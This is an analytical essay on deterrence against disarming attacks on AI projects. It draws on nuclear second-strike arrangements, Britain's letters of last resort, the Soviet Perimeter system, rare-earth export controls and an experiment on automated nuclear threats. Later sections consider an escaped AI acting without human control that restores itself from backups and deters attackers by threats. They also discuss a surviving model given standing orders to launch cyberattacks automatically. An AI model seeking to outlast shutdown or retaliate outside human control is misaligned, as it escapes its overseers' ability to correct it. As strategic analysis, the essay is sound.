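The threat a surviving model poses also fades with time, even if its owner reveals nothing. The attacker keeps improving its defences and can use newer models to find and fix the flaws an older one would exploit. Suppose that on the day of the disarming attack the victim's surviving model could break into 100 of the attacker's important systems, and that better defences halve this number every six months. The model could still break into 25 after a year and about six after two years. If the victim has to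 disable at least 20 to do unacceptable damage, its threat lasts about 14 months.

Warheads age too, but engineers can maintain them for decades, and one that reaches a city is as destructive as ever. If thirty surviving warheads deter a state with 3,000, they will still deter it after it builds another 3,000, unless it also finds a way to stop them.

The damage a victim can do with software depends on how far its model lags behind the attacker's defences. The rule that deterrence requires the ability to retaliate, not parity, therefore holds only in part. In the example, the victim can deter the attacker while up to 14 months behind, but not if it falls further back. A disarming attack makes it harder to stay within that limit. If the loss of chips cut the victim's progress to a third of the attacker's speed, its lag would grow by two months in every three, and after 21 months it could no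 longer deter the attacker.

A government whose weapon gets weaker every month has a reason to use it early. Missile submarines remove that pressure because they can wait for weeks while their government works out what happened and tries to negotiate.

The six-month halving time is hypothetical, and the real one would vary widely between targets. A bank may fix a flaw within days, while industrial equipment can run for decades with few updates. The victim could also download newer open-weight models to search for new flaws, but the attacker could run the same models on its own systems first and fix the flaws they found.

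Nuclear forces may also be subject to this kind of decay. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, written at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) worry that AI will find weaknesses in them faster than governments can respond. The United States began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020 and expects to finish it in 2031, and it plans to keep the class in service until late in the century. Even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade. Generous, Cook and Pruet propose preparing many different ways to strike back and renewing them constantly, so that no single discovery defeats them all, though they admit that this could start an arms race. An AI rival could follow the same advice, but it would have to renew its options much more often than a nuclear state does.

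### Withholding supplies

A threat to withhold supplies avoids the disclosure problem, because everyone can see who makes what, and a country that knows it depends on a supplier still cannot quickly end that dependence. The best recent example is the dispute between the United States and China over rare earths, a group of 17 metals. Some of them go into powerful magnets used in cars, missiles and data centres.

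On 2 April 2025 President Trump announced very high tariffs. Two days later China imposed export controls on seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* describes an immediate fall in exports. In mid-May, after the US Commerce Department clarified its rules on an AI chip made by the Chinese company Huawei, China stopped exporting rare earths entirely. The controls affected all countries, not just the United States.

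*With new export controls on critical minerals, supply concentration risks become reality* (International Energy Agency, 2025) reports that the controls left carmakers in the United States, Europe and elsewhere struggling to get magnets, and that some cut production or temporarily closed factories. Even after trade recovered, European prices for some rare earths were up to six times those in China. Buyers had few alternatives because China makes 94% of magnets of this type.

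On 9 October 2025 China announced much wider controls, covering five more rare earths and, from December, even goods made abroad if certain Chinese rare earths made up more than 0.1% of their value. After Trump met Xi Jinping in South Korea, China paused these measures for a year. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reported that on 9 November 2026 China extended the pause by only two months, to 10 January 2027. The licensing rules of April 2025 still apply, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

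Natalucci and Rebucci (2026) argue that a form of mutual deterrence exists between the United States and China because each can do serious economic damage to the other, the United States through its hold on chips and China through its hold on rare earths. A Carnegie Endowment article (2025) used the phrase "mutually assured disruption" and pointed out that the United States and the Soviet Union had no such leverage because their economies were separate from the start.

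China could still carry out its threat after an attack aimed only at its AI projects, because its refineries would survive and it would only have to stop issuing licences, not launch anything. The enemy also has good reason to believe the threat, because China has done this before.

The damage is much less certain. Despite the disruption in the spring, China's magnet exports fell by only 1.3% in 2025, to 57,390 tonnes, according to Metalnomist's *China's rare earth magnet exports slip in 2025 as controls tighten* (2026). Buyers can also prepare. According to an article in War on the Rocks, American military stockpiles would last several months for some manufacturing, and the carmakers Hyundai and Kia had about a year's stock. A company with a year's stock that can get 15% of its needs from outside China could keep operating for about 14 months. An attacker that planned a disarming strike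 could build up such stocks first, although its purchases might reveal its plan.

Threats to cut off supplies also weaken once they are used, because customers look for other suppliers. New refineries in the United States and Malaysia cut China's share of rare-earth refining from 90% in 2023 to 85% in 2025, and it could fall to 70% by 2035, according to Reuters' *China's rare earth curbs put trillions at risk, says IEA*. This weakening takes years, though, while a software threat might last only months.

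Cutting off a rival's chips, unlike cutting off its rare earths, also slows its AI projects, so the rival may see it as a slow disarming attack rather than retaliation. Only a few actors can make supply threats, namely states that control a scarce product and, within the law, companies such as chipmakers and cloud providers.

### Threats that also hurt their owner

A victim could threaten to publish the weights of its best model. If that model were nearly as capable as the attacker's, publication would bring every other state and company close to the attacker's level, and the attacker would lose much of what it hoped to gain. The victim needs only one surviving copy and an internet connection. Publication can't disarm anyone, so nobody would mistake the ability to publish for a first-strike weapon.

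The threat to publish is also more believable after an attack. In peacetime, the owner would give up its lead by publishing. An owner that has lost most of its chips can no longer make much use of that lead, so it has less to lose.

But the victim can publish its model only once, and the threat weakens quickly. If the best open-weight models are four months behind the victim's, publishing a model more than four months old gives the world little it doesn't already have. An attacker with a stronger unreleased model would lose even less. A dangerous model would make the threat more serious, but the victim could not control who used it or against whom.

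Weapons of mass destruction have the same problem to a greater degree, though AI may make them cheaper to develop. Generous and colleagues wrote in late 2025 that AI did not yet seem to let small groups threaten a nation's survival, but they saw no reason to assume this would last. A weapon that spreads or lingers may kill the owner's people and bystanders as well as the enemy, which makes the threat hard to believe. The owner also has little chance to prove the weapon is ready, since revealing it would give several governments a reason to attack. A company or AI system that made such a threat would probably turn every state against it.

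A nuclear state already has a threat that meets the requirements and that everyone knows about, but others may doubt that it would use nuclear weapons over an attack on an AI project. A government would probably not think a few bombed data centres were worth a nuclear war. It might think so if it were losing the means to defend the country, but it could find it hard to say in advance when attacks on data centres would amount to that.

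### Who gives the order when the leaders are dead

Any threat to retaliate can be doubted, because striking back cannot undo an attack and may bring more destruction. An attacker might hope that the survivors will see this and give up. Britain and the Soviet Union dealt with this problem in different ways.

In Britain only the prime minister, or a deputy the prime minister has named, can order a nuclear launch. John Gower, a retired admiral who worked on nuclear policy at the Ministry of Defence, writes in *United Kingdom* (2019) that each new prime minister is briefed on the options and then writes a letter to the captain of each missile submarine, for use if an attack kills everyone who can order a launch. Only the prime minister knows what the letters contain. According to Forces News' *The mysterious instructions to Britain's Trident-armed subs in case of nuclear apocalypse*, the four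 letters are identical and handwritten, and each is kept in a safe inside another safe.

A captain who suspects that Britain has suffered such an attack must complete a long procedure to confirm it before opening the prime minister's letter. The submarine carries everything it needs to launch, so it does not have to wait for a code. *Command options for PMs' apocalypse letters to nuke sub captains not held* (Pashby, 2026) lists the options the Guardian reported in 2016: retaliate, use your own judgment, go to Australia, or put yourself under American command. The Ministry of Defence told Pashby that it holds no record of these options, and it does not keep old letters.

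The letters deter because an enemy knows they exist but not what they order. Suppose an enemy could destroy everything except one submarine and thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the letter orders retaliation. If retaliation would mean a loss of 100 for the enemy, then by the threshold formula, attacking makes sense only if the prize is worth more than about 33. At an even chance of retaliation, the prize would have to be worth more than 100. So a prime minister who privately decided against retaliating would still leave the country with much of its deterrent.

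The Soviet Union built a system, known in the West as the Dead Hand, to make retaliation possible after an attack had killed its leaders. Perimeter is one part of it. *Is the Dead Hand back?* (Podvig, 2026) describes how the system works. When the warning system detects an attack, the leadership can issue a preliminary command, which allows the command posts to transmit a launch order but does not launch anything. The posts then wait for the order itself. If they lose contact with the leaders and have firm evidence of an attack, such as nuclear explosions on home territory, they can give the order themselves. Perimeter's special missiles then fly over the country and transmit the order to the surviving weapons. Missiles in silos launch without any action by their crews.

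The American analyst Bruce Blair brought the system to public attention. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair 1993) describes a test on 13 November 1984, when a command missile flew from a test site on the Volga and signalled to a long-range missile in Kazakhstan, which then launched. Blair called the system almost entirely automatic, with only a small team to carry out certain steps. Podvig cites a Soviet document showing that the system did not then run without people, although the document's author wanted it to do so in a crisis. According to a retired Russian general who worked on a recent upgrade, it can now run with or without people. Podvig doubts that having a person at the last stage matters much, since an officer deep in a mountain who turns a key whenever a red light comes on adds little judgment.

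Two men who worked on Perimeter told Wired, in an interview quoted in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*, that it was also meant to restrain Soviet leaders. A leader who knows that retaliation is certain has less reason to launch on a doubtful warning. The system could serve this purpose in secret, but it could not deter the Americans until they knew about it, so the Soviet Union gave up part of the benefit by hiding it.

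Such arrangements can also go wrong. Podvig recounts a case from the system's history in which the missile forces' command centre issued a preliminary command by mistake. One missile division followed it and raised its readiness, while the others recognised the error.

### Would a machine's threat be more believable?

A leader might hand the decision to launch nuclear weapons to a computer because it won't hesitate. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, tested whether this makes a nuclear threat more convincing. Participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which President Putin threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon against Britain and other European countries if NATO sends missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. Putin keeps the decision for himself in one version and announces in the other that an AI system will launch automatically.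 Both versions state that British and American intelligence have confirmed the order.

| Study | Participants | Belief that Russia would use nuclear weapons | Willingness to back down |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 800 members of the British public | 12.3 points higher with automation | Higher: 20% strongly opposed defying Putin, against 10.9% |
| February 2024 | About 1,060 members of the British public | Higher with automation | Slightly higher, but not statistically significant |
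| October 2024 | 117 British members of parliament | About 39% in both versions | Higher: support for defying Putin about 9 points lower |

In the first two studies, each person read only one version, so the difference is between groups. Because so few members of parliament took part, each of them read both versions, in random order. For the later studies, the researchers removed a sentence saying that a computer would make the final decision, which made the two versions more alike.

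Oddly, automation made members of parliament more willing to back down without making them think a nuclear attack more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the members may have been less sure of their estimate, since nobody can bargain with a computer. They may also have thought backing down would be easier to explain to voters. The public in the first study thought an accidental launch over 13 points more likely with automation, but the members of parliament did not think it more likely.

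In the first study, 42–47% of the public still supported defying Putin. The researchers also found no sign that the automated threat made people more hostile to Russia or more supportive of military spending. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, the researchers' August 2026 summary, warns that states may want such automated systems for aggression as well as defence.

The study is weaker evidence for an AI rival's second strike than for nuclear blackmail. It concerns a nuclear state threatening to strike first, and its participants knew for certain that the system was on, whereas a real enemy would have to guess. A threat to retaliate after a disarming attack should also be easier to believe than a threat of nuclear attack over Estonia, so automating it would add less credibility.

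An AI rival could copy the idea behind Perimeter by giving a surviving model standing orders to retaliate if it loses contact with its owners. But the model would have trouble knowing whether an attack had happened. Perimeter's command posts look for nuclear explosions, which hardly anything else resembles, while a data centre can go silent because of a storm, a software fault or a cut cable.

Requiring several signs would reduce false alarms. If each of three signs appears by mistake on one day in a hundred, independently of the others, all three coincide on one day in a million, which gives a chance of about 0.4% over ten years. A single sign would cause about 36 false alarms over the same period. But one large network failure could produce all three signs together. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* notes that the American defence authorisation act for the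 2025 fiscal year calls for keeping a human in the loop for nuclear decisions. That provision does not cover an automatic cyberattack.

### Deterring a rival that can restore itself

An attacker that can restore itself from backups has less to fear from retaliation, as a comment on the essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* pointed out.

A surviving rival therefore has to threaten something that a backup can't restore. Deleting an attacker's data does little harm if the attacker keeps copies offline. Publishing its secret weights does lasting harm because they can't be made secret again. Cutting off its chips delays it, and in a race it may fear delay most.

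States are the easiest to threaten, since they have people and territory that they can't replace, and leaders who want to stay in power. The essay warns that this may change once machines do most of the work, because a government that no longer depends on civilians for its economy and army may become more willing to gamble with their safety. It suggests that the most likely result is more reckless bargaining, not a deliberate nuclear war.

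Companies value money, customers, their staff and their freedom to operate. A company that restored its model after six months offline might find that its customers had left, so the threat of even a repairable attack can deter it. The company can threaten much less in return. Its executives could go to prison for a cyberattack, even one in retaliation, and its staff might refuse to take part. Its best lawful threat is to stop serving an enemy that depends on its models. Even this threat is weak against its own government, which can order the company to keep serving it or take the company over.

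Generous and colleagues doubt that deterrence would work at all against an AI system acting without human control. They argue that deterrence needs an opponent that notices threats, weighs costs and changes its behaviour, and that an uncontrolled AI may not share human incentives. Sanctions and legal penalties would have little effect on it. They recommend watching for such systems, keeping detection methods out of AI training data, and preparing teams to respond.

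That conclusion may be too strong. A system that pursues any goal can lose its chance of achieving it, so a threat to that chance could influence the system. But people might not know what the goal was, and a system that was sure it could come back later might treat a defeat as a delay.

Such a system would face a further problem because every deterrent threat includes a promise not to do harm unless attacked. People might readily believe that an escaped AI would retaliate but not that it would otherwise leave them alone. In terms of the threshold formula, waiting would look dangerous, so they would have a reason to attack even if they expected severe retaliation. An AI system that people trusted to keep its promises would be in a stronger position, but it would be less likely to need a deterrent.

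### Knowing who attacked

To retaliate, a victim also has to know who attacked. Satellites can see where a missile comes from, and scientists can study the remains of a nuclear explosion for clues to its origin, so a state that attacks with nuclear weapons can't expect to stay anonymous. Generous and colleagues think AI could change this by making untraceable weapons easier to develop, including sophisticated cyberattacks, and by spreading false evidence about who was responsible.

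Uncertainty about who attacked weakens deterrence much as a more effective disarming strike does. Suppose an attacker has an even chance of disarming its victim and would lose 100 if the victim retaliated. If the victim always knows who attacked, the prize must be worth at least 100 to justify the attack. If the victim could identify the attacker only 30% of the time, the chance of retaliation would fall from 50% to 15%. A prize worth about 18 would then be enough, assuming the attacker still got the prize when it escaped blame.

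If a victim retaliates against a suspect it thinks is 60% likely to be guilty, it has a 40% chance of hitting the wrong target, even if its estimate is sound. It might then face a second war, and a third party could exploit this by framing one rival for an attack on another. With many states, companies and perhaps AI systems competing, there would be more suspects than in the Cold War, when a large nuclear attack on the United States could have come from very few places.

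Attackers are easiest to identify after an open attack. It took little investigation to establish who had bombed the data centres in the Gulf. Covert sabotage is the hardest case, because training runs also fail for ordinary reasons and the victim may not even know that it was attacked. Tracing a hidden cyberattack could take months, and at the halving rate assumed above, a victim that took six months would lose half the targets its surviving model could reach.
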